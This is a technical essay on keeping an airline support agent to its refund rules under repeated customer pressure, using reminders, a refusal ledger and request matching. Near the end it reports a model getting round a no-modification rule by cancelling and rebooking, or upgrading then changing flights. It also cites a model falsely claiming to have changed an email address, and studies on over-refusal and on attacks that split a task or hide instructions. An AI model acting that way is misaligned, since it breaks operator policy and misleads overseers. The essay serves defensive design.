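Bullet points are a habit of style, and a request for an incident report encourages them. To issue a refund, an agent has to select a cancellation tool and fill in a booking number, which gives it a distinct moment to consider the rule. Models also tend to imitate their own earlier messages. Gamage notes that a model which used bullet points at turn 10 could see them at turn 16 and continue the pattern. The airline agent's history contains refusals from turns 3, 6, 9 and 12, which may help it keep refusing, at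 least until it makes a first concession. But the airline customer argues against a rule repeatedly, which Gamage's users never did. The rules in Gamage's test also arrived in a file at turn 2, not in a system prompt.

Some evidence also suggests that long conversations do little harm by themselves. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which models retained key facts and instructions through a very long conversation full of distractions. But the experiment mainly tested recall, and a model can recall a rule without following it. For this reason, *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) treats recalling a rule and following it as separate abilities.

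The method of measurement carries over to the airline more than the ten-turn interval does. The operator could have simulated customers ask for a forbidden refund for the first time at turns 5, 10, 15 and 20, after ordinary questions about baggage and seats, and record how often the agent refuses. A second set of conversations, in which customers ask repeatedly, would separate the effect of pressure from the effect of conversation length. The operator should then run both sets again with reminders to learn whether they restore adherence and for how long.

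### Reminders as a push towards a lower level of drift

Dongre and colleagues did insert reminders, and they proposed a simple model of the effect. Let D be their measure of a model's distance from the reference model, GPT-4.1. From one turn to the next, the distance changes like this:

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

The term g is the model's systematic tendency to drift or recover, η is random variation, and δ is the correction from a reminder, which is zero when there is none. To locate the level at which drift settles, the researchers used their regression:

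D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b·D(t)

At the settling level, D\*, the average change is zero, so 0 = a + b·D\* and D\* = −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B without reminders, a was 29.202 and b was −1.432, which gives D\* = 20.4. With reminders, a was 42.927 and b was −2.444, which gives D\* = 17.6. This is the paper's main example of reminders lowering the level of drift. By the same calculation, D\* for the larger Llama 3.1 70B rose with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7.

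Judging by their size, these numbers come from a writing task, not from customer service. In that task, a model rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed constraints, such as a formal tone and exactly three bullet points, while the user made increasingly incompatible requests. Reminders came at turns 3 and 6.

In the experiment with simulated customers, the three models tested received reminders of the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7, and the average distance fell by 6% to 12%. A simulated customer who drifts less would be more persistent about the refund, so this is only indirect evidence that reminders would keep an airline's agent to its policy.

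The fitted lines also give weak support for a settling level. Each line predicts that any difference between D and D\* will be multiplied by 1 + b at the next turn. For the 8B model without reminders, this factor is −0.43, so a difference of 1 shrinks to 0.43 on the other side of D\*, and then to 0.19. With reminders the factor is −1.44, so a difference of 1 grows to 1.44 and then to 2.09, switching sides of D\* each turn. That line describes a process that never settles at 17.6. The cause may be too little data, since an eight-turn conversation has only seven turn-to-turn changes and the reminders came at just two points.

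A negative slope also does not prove that anything pulls the model back. The slope b would be about −1 even if the distance varied at random around a fixed average, with no influence from one turn to the next. Llama 70B's slopes were close to that, at −1.05 and −1.01.

Dongre and colleagues also give an upper bound on how far the model can be from its settling level:

|D(t) − D\*| ≤ λᵗ·|D(0) − D\*| + (ε − δ̄) / (1 − λ)

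Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, ε is the largest possible random change and δ̄ is the average strength of the reminders. The first term shrinks towards zero as the conversation continues. If δ̄ is larger than ε, the second term is negative. With λ = 0.5, ε = 1 and δ̄ = 2, it equals −2, so the bound eventually requires a distance to be negative, which is impossible. The paper presents the result as an aid to interpretation, and an operator cannot use it to calculate how often to remind an agent.

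In the recurrence, a single reminder subtracts from D at one turn, after which the model's usual tendencies take over again. If this is right, the reminder's benefit should fade and only repeated reminders would keep drift low, which an operator can check.

### Reminding when the agent drifts

A harness could save effort by inserting a reminder only when the agent's behaviour has changed. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, using 1,200 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, all four models rated 18 symptoms in the student's latest messages, for a total score between 0 and 54. A falling score meant the model was losing its assigned character.

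The researchers combined two kinds of timing with two kinds of text. Scheduled reminders came after messages 8, 16 and 24. Triggered reminders came whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from the conversation's first rating. The text was either the complete description of the student or a two-sentence instruction to remember the persona in the system prompt.

In another condition, tested only with triggered timing, a separate monitor model compared the current ratings with the first ones and wrote two to four sentences about the symptoms that had become too weak or too strong. Every reminder was a user-role message visible for a single reply. The table's last column shows how much more slowly the score declined than with no reminder, measured from the second rating onwards.

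| Text | Timing | Reminders per conversation | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Full description | Scheduled | 3 | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description | Triggered | 4 (median) | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Two-sentence reminder | Scheduled | 3 | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder | Triggered | 5 (median) | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
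| Written for the lapse | Triggered | 3 (median) | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Triggering reminders based on measured drift had no clear advantage over scheduling them. The small difference between the two could be due to chance, and the triggered versions typically used more reminders and also required ratings. Leins and colleagues suggest that such a trigger activates only after the behaviour has already changed substantially, whereas a scheduled reminder can come earlier. A different threshold might work better.

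The two-sentence reminder pointed back to the full description without restating it, a kind of reminder that Nakash and colleagues did not test. It helped less than restating the description, and its benefit was not statistically significant for a student with milder symptoms. This supports repeating the refund conditions rather than telling the agent to remember them.

The effect of each reminder also faded quickly, as the recurrence would predict. Under the fixed schedule with the full description, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points from one rating to the next when there was a reminder between them, and fell by 5.2 when there wasn't. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because the 5.2-point average includes the steep early decline before the first reminder. In separate runs with five scheduled reminders instead of three, the total decline shrank only from 13.1 to 12.8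 points with the full description and from 16.0 to 14.4 with the short reminder.

The instructions written for the observed lapse did far better than the rest, but the 87% probably overstates their value. The monitor saw the same 18 ratings the researchers used to measure success, so its instructions could target those ratings directly. This condition also added a second model and information about the recent conversation, and the experiment cannot separate their effects from that of the wording.

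The same approach could plausibly apply to the airline agent. Suppose the agent writes at turn 12, "I'd love to make an exception for you, let me see what I can do." A monitor could insert this before the next reply: "Your last message implied that an exception is possible. This ticket meets none of the conditions for a refund. Correct that impression." Unlike a copy of the policy, this instruction addresses the concession the agent just made.

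A late reminder can still help an agent that is playing a character, but it may come too late for one that has to refuse a request. If an agent playing a distracted student sounds too attentive for a few messages, it can become distracted again, and the conversation is only slightly worse. Once an agent has refunded a ticket it should have refused to refund, a reminder is useless. The agent may also refuse firmly at turns 3, 6, 9 and 12 and then give in at turn 15, without any earlier change for a monitor to measure. Monitoring for drift may catch an agent whose refusals are softening, but drift cannot be the only trigger for a reminder.

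### Reminding at particular events

An event trigger responds to what has just happened in the conversation, so the harness can insert the reminder before the decision it is meant to influence. Bui built OpenDev's reminders this way after observing that the agent ignored parts of its system prompt in sessions with more than about 15 tool calls. For instance, it stopped running the required tests after editing code.

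After each round of tool use, OpenDev's harness checks for eight conditions:

- a tool failed and the agent did not try again
- the agent has read files or searched five or more times in a row without changing anything
- the agent is retrying an action that the user denied
- the agent is about to finish with items left on its task list
- the agent is still working after completing the list
- the user approved a plan that the agent has not started
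- a helper agent returned results that the agent has not used
- the agent finished without describing what it did

Each condition has its own short text, and the harness fills in details such as the unfinished items. Bui reports that specific texts worked better than general ones. Six messages for different kinds of error replaced a generic "try again", including one that told the agent to reread a file that had changed since it last opened it.

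OpenDev also limits how often it repeats reminders. It sends the one about unfinished items at most twice, those about errors at most three times, and several others only once. Before Bui added these limits, some reminders appeared on every cycle, and the agent began responding to them instead of doing its work. This may be less likely when the harness deletes each reminder after one reply, as Nakash and colleagues did.

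Bui reports that the reminders resolved each of these failures but acknowledges that the project lacks a systematic quantitative evaluation. The design is therefore good engineering practice with an unknown effect size. It also addresses lapses by an agent whose user wants it to succeed, and none of the eight conditions involves a user arguing for something forbidden.

At the airline, the easiest event to detect is the agent's call to the cancellation tool. The harness can hold the call, show the agent the refund conditions and the booking record, and ask it to decide again. This reminder is most useful for conditions that code cannot check. Like any check on a tool, it does not prevent the agent from making promises to the customer.

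To cover promises, the harness could insert the relevant rule before every reply once the agent has refused a refund. The customer in the example would see ordinary service until turn 3, and from turn 4 the agent would have the conditions in its context for every reply. The harness would only have to detect the refusal, without measuring drift or predicting the turn at which the customer's argument will succeed. None of these experiments tested this combination, but it follows from how briefly transient reminders worked in the study by Leins and colleagues.

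When a reminder reaches its limit, OpenDev accepts the agent's judgement and lets it continue. This is reasonable when the worst outcome is an unfinished task that the programmer can see, but the airline should not copy it. If an airline agent requests a forbidden cancellation again after two reminders, the harness should block the request or pass the customer to an employee.

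## Keeping a written record of refused requests

A reminder restates the rule, but the agent still has to apply it again each time the customer asks. At turn 15, it must decide again whether the ticket qualifies, and by then the customer has mentioned a lost job, a mistaken booking and a promise made by phone, all of which are in its context. A refusal ledger, the harness's record of refused requests, preserves the outcome of the first decision.

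The idea comes from dialogue state tracking, which developers of booking and enquiry systems used long before large language models. Such a system keeps a form with named slots. If a caller asks for a flight to Boston on Friday, the tracker fills in the destination and the day. If the caller then says Saturday, it changes only the day. The component that chooses the system's next step reads this form instead of the whole conversation. Because speech recognition makes mistakes, many trackers also stored a probability for each possible value. A tracker mainly records what the user wants, whereas a refusal ledger also records what the agent decided and why.

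### What an entry contains

Each entry covers one refused request. The table shows a possible layout, filled in after the airline agent's first refusal.

| Field | Purpose | Content after turn 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Requested action | Sets the scope of the refusal | Cancel with a refund of any amount |
| Object | Limits the refusal to one booking | Reservation K7Q2MD |
| Rule applied | Lets the harness fetch the exact wording | Cancellation rule, current version |
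| Evidence seen | Gives the facts and where they came from | Booking record: basic economy, nine days old, no insurance, flight operating |
| Turn | Locates the refusal in the history | 3 |
| Repeats | Counts later requests for the same thing | 0 |
| Reopens if | States what would change the answer | The airline cancels the flight, or the booking record proves wrong |

The last field is the easiest to get wrong. Let A mean that the customer booked within the past 24 hours, B that the airline cancelled the flight, C that the customer has insurance, and D that the customer has a reason the insurance covers. The policy allows a refund on this ticket if

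A or B or (C and D)

A refusal is therefore correct only if all three grounds fail, and the request should be reopened if one of them could now be true. A cannot become true, because the ticket is nine days old. D alone would not help, because the customer has no insurance. The reopening condition is therefore that B becomes true or the booking record turns out to contain an error. An entry that gave the reason only as "non-refundable fare" would not show which grounds had failed or what could reopen the request.

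### From the first refusal to expiry

To record a refusal, the harness first has to detect it. Searching replies for phrases such as "I can't" is unreliable. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, compared such a search with the verdicts of two judge models on 7,664 prompts. The search put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate higher than the judges did (32.8% vs. 20.9%) because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. It put Claude Opus 5's rate lower (7.0% vs. 11.5%) because that model phrased its refusals conversationally. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a classification of refusals, includes implicit ones that contain no refusal phrase. For example, an airline agent might answer a refund request with "I can help you book a new flight."

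The agent's own model could write the entry through a tool call, without a second model. But a model that refuses inconsistently may also describe its decisions badly, and the small model that Varshney and Yadav tested almost never listed its current rules correctly. A second model could instead read the reply and write the entry. Jordan compared two judge models with a human on 100 replies, chosen mostly because they were hard to judge. The judges agreed with each other on 89 replies, and with the human on 81 of those. In seven of the other eight, the judges labelled the reply a refusal and the human labelled it an answer. A ledger with the same bias would contain some refusals that never happened.

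Ordinary code is the best tool for filling in the parts of the record that it can read directly. It can copy the reservation number, the booking date and the insurance status from the tool result, count the turns and fetch the rule's wording from the policy. A model then only has to identify the requested action and choose the rule from a list.

The harness can check an entry before saving it by requiring a quotation from the reply. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to copy 4 to 12 consecutive words from the point where a reply starts to decline. Code can then confirm that those words occur in the reply, which exposes an invented refusal. But the prompt requires an empty answer when the refusal is only implicit, so those refusals must be recorded another way.

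The other check compares the entry with the tool log, because an agent's words and actions can differ. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) labels the two separately for this reason. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, found that one small model, Ministral 3 8B, told 20% of verified customers that it had changed their email address when it had not called the tool. If the log shows that the airline agent cancelled the reservation, an entry recording a refusal is false.

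When the customer writes again, the harness looks for an entry that covers the new message, which is difficult if the customer has reworded the request. It then inserts the entry as a transient message along with the rule. The message should include the facts and the reopening condition, because an agent told only "you already refused this" has a precedent to follow but can't tell whether it still applies.

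The harness should delete an entry when its reopening condition comes true. If the airline cancels the flight, for example, the agent should decide again with the new facts. The harness should also delete entries when the operator changes the rule they cite. Deleting an entry is safer than marking it as expired, for the same reason that a reminder should leave out withdrawn rules.

It is less clear whether a refusal record should expire when the conversation ends. If the harness stores the record with the reservation, it will still be there when the customer closes the chat and starts another. Reminders lost some of their benefit against this tactic in the IBM experiment. But a mistaken refusal would also carry over to the new chat, so the harness should look up the booking again before the agent relies on a stored record.

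### The refund request through five turns

In the airline conversation, the action, object, rule and first turn do not change after turn 3. The table shows how the other fields change after each request.

| Turn | Evidence in the record | Repeats | Has the reopening condition come true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Booking record: nine days old, no insurance, flight operating | 0 | No |
| 6 | Same booking record, checked again | 1 | No |
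| 9 | Adds: customer reports losing a job; the rule lists no such ground | 2 | No |
| 12 | Adds: customer calls the booking a mistake; the 24-hour period had already passed | 3 | No |
| 15 | Adds: customer reports a promise by phone; the rule lists no such ground | 4 | No |

The harness looks up the flight and the booking each time, because either could have changed since turn 3. It keeps the customer's claims separate from the facts in the database. Before the agent replies at turn 15, the harness could insert this: "Reservation K7Q2MD may not be refunded. It was booked more than 24 hours ago and has no insurance, and the flight is operating (checked just now). The customer has asked five times. Job loss, a mistaken booking and a reported promise do not meet the rule. Reconsider if the airline cancels the flight or the booking record changes."

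If the airline had cancelled the flight between turns 12 and 15, the harness would have removed the entry before the agent replied. The agent could then grant the refund without having to go against four earlier refusals in its notes.

### What happens after an agent has said no

No published experiment appears to compare the same agent with and without a refusal ledger. The closest is Varshney and Yadav's test of a rule list supplied by the harness, but that list contained formatting rules, not past decisions. The case for a ledger therefore rests on related research, such as studies of how a refusal earlier in the conversation affects the next answer.

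Okamoto and colleagues found that resisting pressure once can make a model firmer. In a follow-up to their experiment with purchasing assistants, the system prompt included an instruction to follow all laws whatever the user asked. The employee's first message was either a plain purchase request or one that added that a manager wanted the cheap, uncertified supplier. If the model recommended a certified supplier anyway, the employee wrote again to say the manager had just asked for the cheapest option.

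The table shows how often, in percent, five models kept to the certified supplier after that second message. The regulation carried a small, unlikely fine in one setting and mentioned no fine in the other.

| Model | Small fine, plain first request | Small fine, after resisting the manager | No fine, plain first request | No fine, after resisting the manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25 | 95 | 89 | 83 |
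| Llama 4 Maverick | 31 | 67 | 89 | 90 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 46 | 80 | 79 | 96 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 13 | 28 | 35 | 62 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 50 | 0 | 40 | no data |

DeepSeek's rise from 25% to 95% is the most striking result, but it disappeared when there was no fine. GLM got worse, although its 0% is based on about six conversations. Six of the other seven models already held firm at least 92% of the time with a small fine and a plain first request, so they had little room to improve. Three of those six did slightly worse after resisting the manager. The seventh model had no usable data.

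Conversations went on to a second message only if the model complied at first, which could have selected the firmer answers. This explains little of DeepSeek's result, since it complied at first in 92% of its conversations under pressure from the manager. The type of pressure seems to matter more. DeepSeek withstood the manager in only 14% of conversations after resisting a complaint about a tight budget, and in 33% after resisting an employee's claim to be able to approve exceptions. It did best when it had already rejected nearly the same argument. This is a reason for a ledger to record which arguments the agent has already considered, as the airline's record does from turn 9.

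The effect came from the model's own refusal in the conversation history, with no separate record. The airline agent's history also contains its earlier refusals, so a ledger might add little while they remain there in full. A ledger is more useful once compaction has removed them, when the original refusal was vague, or in a new conversation.

Jordan studied a different sequence, the door-in-the-face technique, in which a person makes a large request, expects a refusal, and then asks for what they really wanted. The airline customer might demand a full refund and then ask for half. Jordan's small requests were for opinions, such as which advertising agency is most complacent. The large version of that request was for a ranking of every agency, presented as objectively correct, with an insult for anyone who disagreed. Jordan gave nine models 60 such small requests each, repeating every request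 ten times in each condition, and counted a reply as compliance only if two judge models from other companies agreed that it was.

The next table gives the percentage of small requests the models answered when asked directly, after a large request on another topic, and after a larger version of the same request. The models fully or partly declined most of the large requests.

| Model | Asked directly | After the unrelated large request | After the related large request |
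|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2 | 44.0 | 65.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.7 | 16.3 | 32.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.0 | 13.5 | 36.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.8 | 0.3 | 12.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2 | 35.3 | 41.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.8 | 33.0 | 49.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.8 | 2.0 | 10.2 |

A refusal in the conversation history made four of Anthropic's models more likely to answer the smaller request, and made Haiku, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro less likely to answer it. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent that has refused once is more likely to refuse the next time. Opus 5 answered the small request 42.3% of the time when it had clearly refused the large one, and at least 97% of the time otherwise. If the airline agent's refusal contains a partial concession, the ledger should record that concession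 instead of logging the reply as a plain refusal.

Asking for an opinion is quite different from asking for a refund. Jordan also tested requests from public benchmarks, most of which asked for something usable, such as instructions or a message to send. No model became significantly more willing to grant those after refusing a larger version. Jordan inferred from the models' behaviour, but did not test directly, that a model tends to stay consistent with the scope of its own refusal. A model that refused to give a ranking can offer a single opinion without contradicting itself, but a smaller piece of what it refused still falls within the refusal. If this is right, the words "of any amount" in the airline's entry are useful because they put half a refund inside the scope of the original decision.

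The third study is the closest to how an agent would use a ledger. Basta and colleagues had seven models act as support agents who could change a customer's email address only after the system had verified the customer. A status line in the customer's first message showed that the code was valid, that it was invalid, or that no check had taken place. The system prompt described this result as authoritative and impossible for the agent to override. The simulated customer then claimed expertise, cited a source, said that other people agreed, or repeated the demand.

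Five of the models never made the change without valid verification in 960 conversations each, and they acted on at least 98% of verified requests. Repeating the demand produced no violation in any of the seven models. One of the five, Llama 3.3 70B, had abandoned correct answers to exam questions in 96% to 100% of conversations when Basta and colleagues challenged it, and had given in to the IBM attacker in most airline conversations. The explicit result from the system may have left the customer nothing to dispute, whereas the IBM attacker could invent facts and the agent had no status line that contradicted them.

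Some models changed the address despite the status line. Ministral 3 3B did so in 12.9% of conversations where no check had taken place and in 3.1% where the code was invalid, mostly after the customer claimed authority. For Ministral 3 8B, the figures were 2.5% and zero. Both models did better when the code had been found invalid than when it had not been checked, which mildly supports recording a refusal as a decision the system has reached.

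However, every conversation contained a status line, so the experiment cannot show how much the line itself helped. The task was also simpler than the airline's, with one rule and one fact to check. The line reported the current state of an outside check, not the agent's past decision. An airline ledger should do the same where possible, showing a result that code has just recalculated from the booking record. The status line was also inside the customer's message, so a customer could type a fake one.

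### How a ledger can go wrong

A ledger makes mistakes last longer. Suppose the agent opens the wrong reservation at turn 3 and records in the ledger that the customer has no insurance. It then reads this error in an official-looking note before every reply, when without the ledger it might have checked again at turn 6 and found the insurance.

Okamoto and colleagues report that mistakes can persist in a similar way. After Kimi K2.5 had recommended an uncertified supplier, it was given a neutral request to double-check. It corrected itself 62% of the time when the employee had applied no pressure, and 20% of the time when the employee had mentioned a tight budget. However, only the tight-budget set-up included the instruction to follow all laws. With that instruction in both, the correction rate was 50% without pressure and 20% with the tight budget, and the 20% figure is based on about five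 conversations. The result suggests that errors persist, but it doesn't reliably measure how often.

Agents also refuse requests they should have accepted. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in conversations about mental health, one user said they had commented on how alcohol affects people as they age, and the model replied that it could not give medical advice. The user would have preferred to be asked what they meant. An agent that is unsure what the customer wants should likewise ask before the harness records anything. If the customer disputes a recorded fact, the harness should check the database again instead of repeating its earlier copy.

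A model may fail to act on a record even when the record is current and correct. Ministral 3 8B refused 50.4% of the customers whom the status line reported as verified. An operator needs to test whether its model can use a record before relying on one.

A refusal can also wrongly affect how the agent handles other requests. After refusing the refund, for example, the agent might refuse to discuss a second reservation. On Jordan's opinion questions, five models became significantly less willing to answer after an unrelated large request. But starting with a harmless factual question reduced compliance on all nine models, and it reduced GPT-5 mini's compliance more than the unrelated request did. The drop on those questions may therefore have come from having any earlier exchange.

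The benchmark requests give better evidence. An innocuous opening question made little difference to them, while an earlier refusal in the same category reduced compliance with the next request by about 6 to 28 percentage points in the five models with at least 30 test requests. Jordan ran each request only once per condition, so these figures are rough. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) describes an 86-turn conversation in which refusals stayed concentrated in questions about the model's provider and its policies, while the model answered other questions normally. A single conversation can't show how common this pattern is.

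A ledger could make refusals more likely to spread to unrelated requests, because it keeps the word "refused" in front of the model at every turn. The object field can help somewhat if the inserted text states exactly what the refusal covers, for instance "This decision concerns only a refund for reservation K7Q2MD. Help with other requests as usual." The harness can also leave the entry out when the customer asks about something else, such as baggage.

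The third failure comes from what the entry leaves out. A schema might have fields for booking date and insurance but none for flight status. If the airline cancels the flight at turn 10, the record doesn't change, and the agent keeps refusing a customer who is now entitled to a refund. Code can prevent this by building the reopening condition from every ground in the rule, including those the customer has never mentioned, but it can't supply grounds that the written rule lacks. If the airline's employees can in fact grant exceptions, the promise at turn 15 might be genuine, and the harness needs a source where it can check. As with a checklist, the full policy should also stay in the context beside the entry.

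All three failures turn away customers who deserve help, so a test that measures only the attack success rate would miss them. A ledger could score well simply by making the agent stubborn. Basta and colleagues separate stubbornness from good judgement with two formulas from signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the rate at which the agent gives way when the user is right, and F is the rate when the user is wrong. z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher d′ means the agent is better at telling the two kinds of user apart, and a higher c means it is more reluctant to give way to anyone.

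In the exam-question study, users who claimed expertise challenged GPT-6 Luna's answers. The model gave way to 60.8% of users who were right and 6.7% of those who were wrong. Its d′, a measure of how well it distinguished the two groups, was 1.75, and its c, a measure of its reluctance to give way, was 0.60. The researchers then told it to change an answer only if the user's argument survived a fresh check. It now gave way to 31.9% of correct users and 0.7% of mistaken ones. Its c rose to 1.40, but its d′ was 1.86, which was not a clear improvement. With the same instruction, Llama gave way to 10.7% of mistaken users, down from 97.3%, but also to only 38.0% of correct ones, down from 98.6%.

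An airline could test a ledger in the same way. Half of the simulated customers would keep asking for a refund although nothing had changed, and the other half would have their flight cancelled at turn 10. Each conversation would run once with the ledger and once with only the ordinary history, which already contains the agent's earlier refusals. If the ledger works as intended, fewer customers in the first group will get a refund with it than without it, and the number in the second group will stay the same.

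## Recognising a refused request when it returns in other words

After turn 3, the airline's ledger contains one entry, which rules out a refund of any amount on reservation K7Q2MD. Suppose the customer later writes "cancel it", and then "credit me the fare". Both times the customer is asking for the refund that the agent has already refused, but the two messages have no words in common. If the harness doesn't recognise them as the same request, it never retrieves the entry, and the agent decides as though there were no ledger. The harness could also make the opposite mistake with "cancel my seat selection", which sounds like the refused request but asks for something the customer may be entitled to.

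The table lists four ways to match a new request with an old refusal.

| Method | Input | Output | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fingerprint | The tool call the agent wants to make | Same as an earlier call, or different | Any changed argument makes it a different call |
| Sentence similarity | The new message and the refused one | A similarity score | Similar wording can have different meanings, and the reverse |
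| Judge model | The new message, recent turns and the ledger | The matching entry, or none | The model may go by how suspicious the conversation sounds |
| Reduction to effect | A message or a proposed tool call | Action, object and effect | Several harmless steps can add up to the refused effect |

### Fingerprints of tool calls

Bui uses a hash function in OpenDev to catch a coding agent that is stuck in a loop. The function turns a text into a short code, and identical texts always give the same code. The harness hashes the name and arguments of each tool call and keeps the latest 20 codes. When a code appears three times, the harness skips the call and inserts a warning to try something else. If the agent ignores the warning and makes the same call again, the harness halts execution, which the model can't ignore, and asks the user whether to allow the call.

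The airline would need to change this in two ways. The harness should compare even the first cancellation call with the ledger, because a single cancellation loses the airline the fare, whereas three attempts to read a missing file are harmless. It should also hash only the tool's name and the reservation number, because including a free-text reason for cancelling would change the hash whenever the customer gave a new reason.

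Fingerprints still don't cover most of the conversation, because an agent that refuses makes no cancellation call to hash. They also won't match if the agent gives the customer the same money another way, such as by issuing a voucher for the fare through a different tool.

Hashing the customer's wording does not reliably identify a refused request that returns in other words. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) examined caches, which store the steps an agent took for one request and reuse them when a similar request arrives. A cache that hashed request templates found a match 69.3% of the time, but only 48.1% of its matches were correct. For example, "Check email from Alice" and "Send email to Alice" produced similar templates, although they call for different tools.

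### Similarity between sentences

An embedding model converts a sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, so that sentences with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity between vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The harness would treat a message as a repeat if the similarity between its vector and that of the refused request passed a chosen threshold.

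No similarity threshold works well. In *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It*, "Check NVDA price" and "What's NVDA trading at?" had a similarity of about 0.65, below typical thresholds, while "check email" and "send email" were near matches. On a test with eight kinds of request, a cache with a fixed threshold was right 37.9% of the time.

*Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) gives the general reason. Let k be the stored request, q⁺ a message that should match it and q⁻ one that should not. If

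cos(k, q⁻) ≥ cos(k, q⁺)

then any threshold low enough to accept q⁺ also accepts q⁻. Such pairs are common, because an added condition can change the right answer while barely moving the vector. Imagine that "refund my ticket, since you cancelled the flight" scores 0.9 against the airline customer's original request, and "credit me the fare" scores 0.6. A threshold of 0.8 would catch only the customer who may now deserve a refund.

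Models can make a similar mistake when they learn to refuse. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, removed the harmful part from harmful training requests, so that a request to break into a filing cabinet became one to open it legally. Before safety training, a Llama 3 model refused 3.6% of these harmless versions. After training that mixed refusals with ordinary helpful answers, it refused 71.4% of them, and 45.4% when the researchers reworded them to be much less like the originals. The experiment changed a model's weights and did not test a matcher, but it shows how readily a system that has learned from resemblance refuses harmless requests.

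### A judge that reads the ledger

The harness can instead give a second model the new message and the ledger, and ask which entry, if any, the message repeats. Unlike a similarity score, the second model can use context. For example, "Can you do it now?" is ambiguous by itself, but after a discussion of a refund it is clearly another request for the refund.

It is less clear how much of the conversation the judge should see. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors on conversations in which a user split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. They allowed each monitor to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations. A monitor that saw only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful conversations, and monitors that saw everything up to that point caught 94% to 96%.

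Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found no such benefit in *DeepContext*. They gave four models either a full conversation or its last five turns, and asked them to detect attempts to get around safety rules. Three did worse with the full conversation and the fourth did equally well with either. The two studies may have reached different results because they used different kinds of attack. A monitor has to see all the pieces of a divided task to recognise it, but extra text can distract it from an attack that is already visible. A judge with a ledger may avoid this trade-off, because it can read the last few turns with a short record of older refusals. Neither study tested this.

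The judge's instructions also affect how well it works. Pramod and colleagues also tested conversations in which the harmful instruction was hidden in a tool result. They measured AUC, the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful conversation higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A monitor that looked for harmful intent anywhere in the conversation scored 0.96 on divided tasks but only 0.52 on hidden instructions. A monitor that judged the agent's latest action scored 0.95 on divided tasks and 0.99 on hidden instructions. When the airline agent is about to use a tool, the judge should therefore give more weight to what the call will do than to how the customer sounds.

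Even monitors that were supposed to judge actions often flagged agents that had done nothing wrong. Most of the models that Pramod and colleagues used as monitors flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. These false flags are acceptable if a flag only makes the harness retrieve a ledger entry. If the harness treated each flag as a violation, it would interrupt many customers whom the agent had handled correctly.

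### Matching on the effect

The fourth method describes each request by its action, its object and its effect (what will change if the agent agrees). A model can choose these from fixed lists, and ordinary code can then compare them with the ledger. The table shows this for several messages after the first refusal.

| Customer's message | Action | Object | Effect | Same as the refused request? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
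| "Cancel it" | Cancel | K7Q2MD | Fare returned | Yes |
| "Credit me the fare" | Issue credit | K7Q2MD | Fare returned | Yes |
| "Half of it as a voucher, then" | Issue voucher | K7Q2MD | Part of the fare returned | Yes |
| "What would cancelling involve?" | Explain | K7Q2MD | None | No |
| "Cancel my return flight" | Cancel | Another reservation | Fare returned | No |

If the harness compared only the actions, it would miss the credit and the voucher, and wrongly match the cancellation of another reservation. Comparing the object and the effect gives the right answer in all five rows. The method also works on tool calls, so the harness can recognise a voucher as a refund even if the customer never used the word "refund".

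The model can still put a message in the wrong category. In the caching study, which had 20 kinds of request, clustering sentence vectors identified the right kind 49.1% of the time, and a classifier trained on a few examples was only six percentage points better. The airline needs far fewer categories of effect, perhaps "money returned", "flight changed" and "nothing changed", which should make the task easier.

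An agent may also find another route to a forbidden result without any prompting. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes tests on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, in which an airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights. When a customer wanted a different date, the model sometimes cancelled the reservation and booked a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification". It appeared to act out of sympathy for customers in distress. A matcher that looks for the word "modify" would miss this, but one that compares effects would detect that the customer's flight date had changed.

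Anthropic found that the model stopped using such loopholes when the policy said it was meant to prevent any path to a modification, including indirect ones. The airline's refund rule and ledger entries should likewise name both the forbidden result, such as "no part of the fare may be returned in any form", and the usual ways of reaching it.

### Requests split into harmless parts

Claude Opus 4.5 also found a workaround in which every step was permitted. It upgraded the customer from basic economy to a higher cabin, which allows changes, and then changed the flights. In some cases it could then move the customer back to the cheaper cabin.

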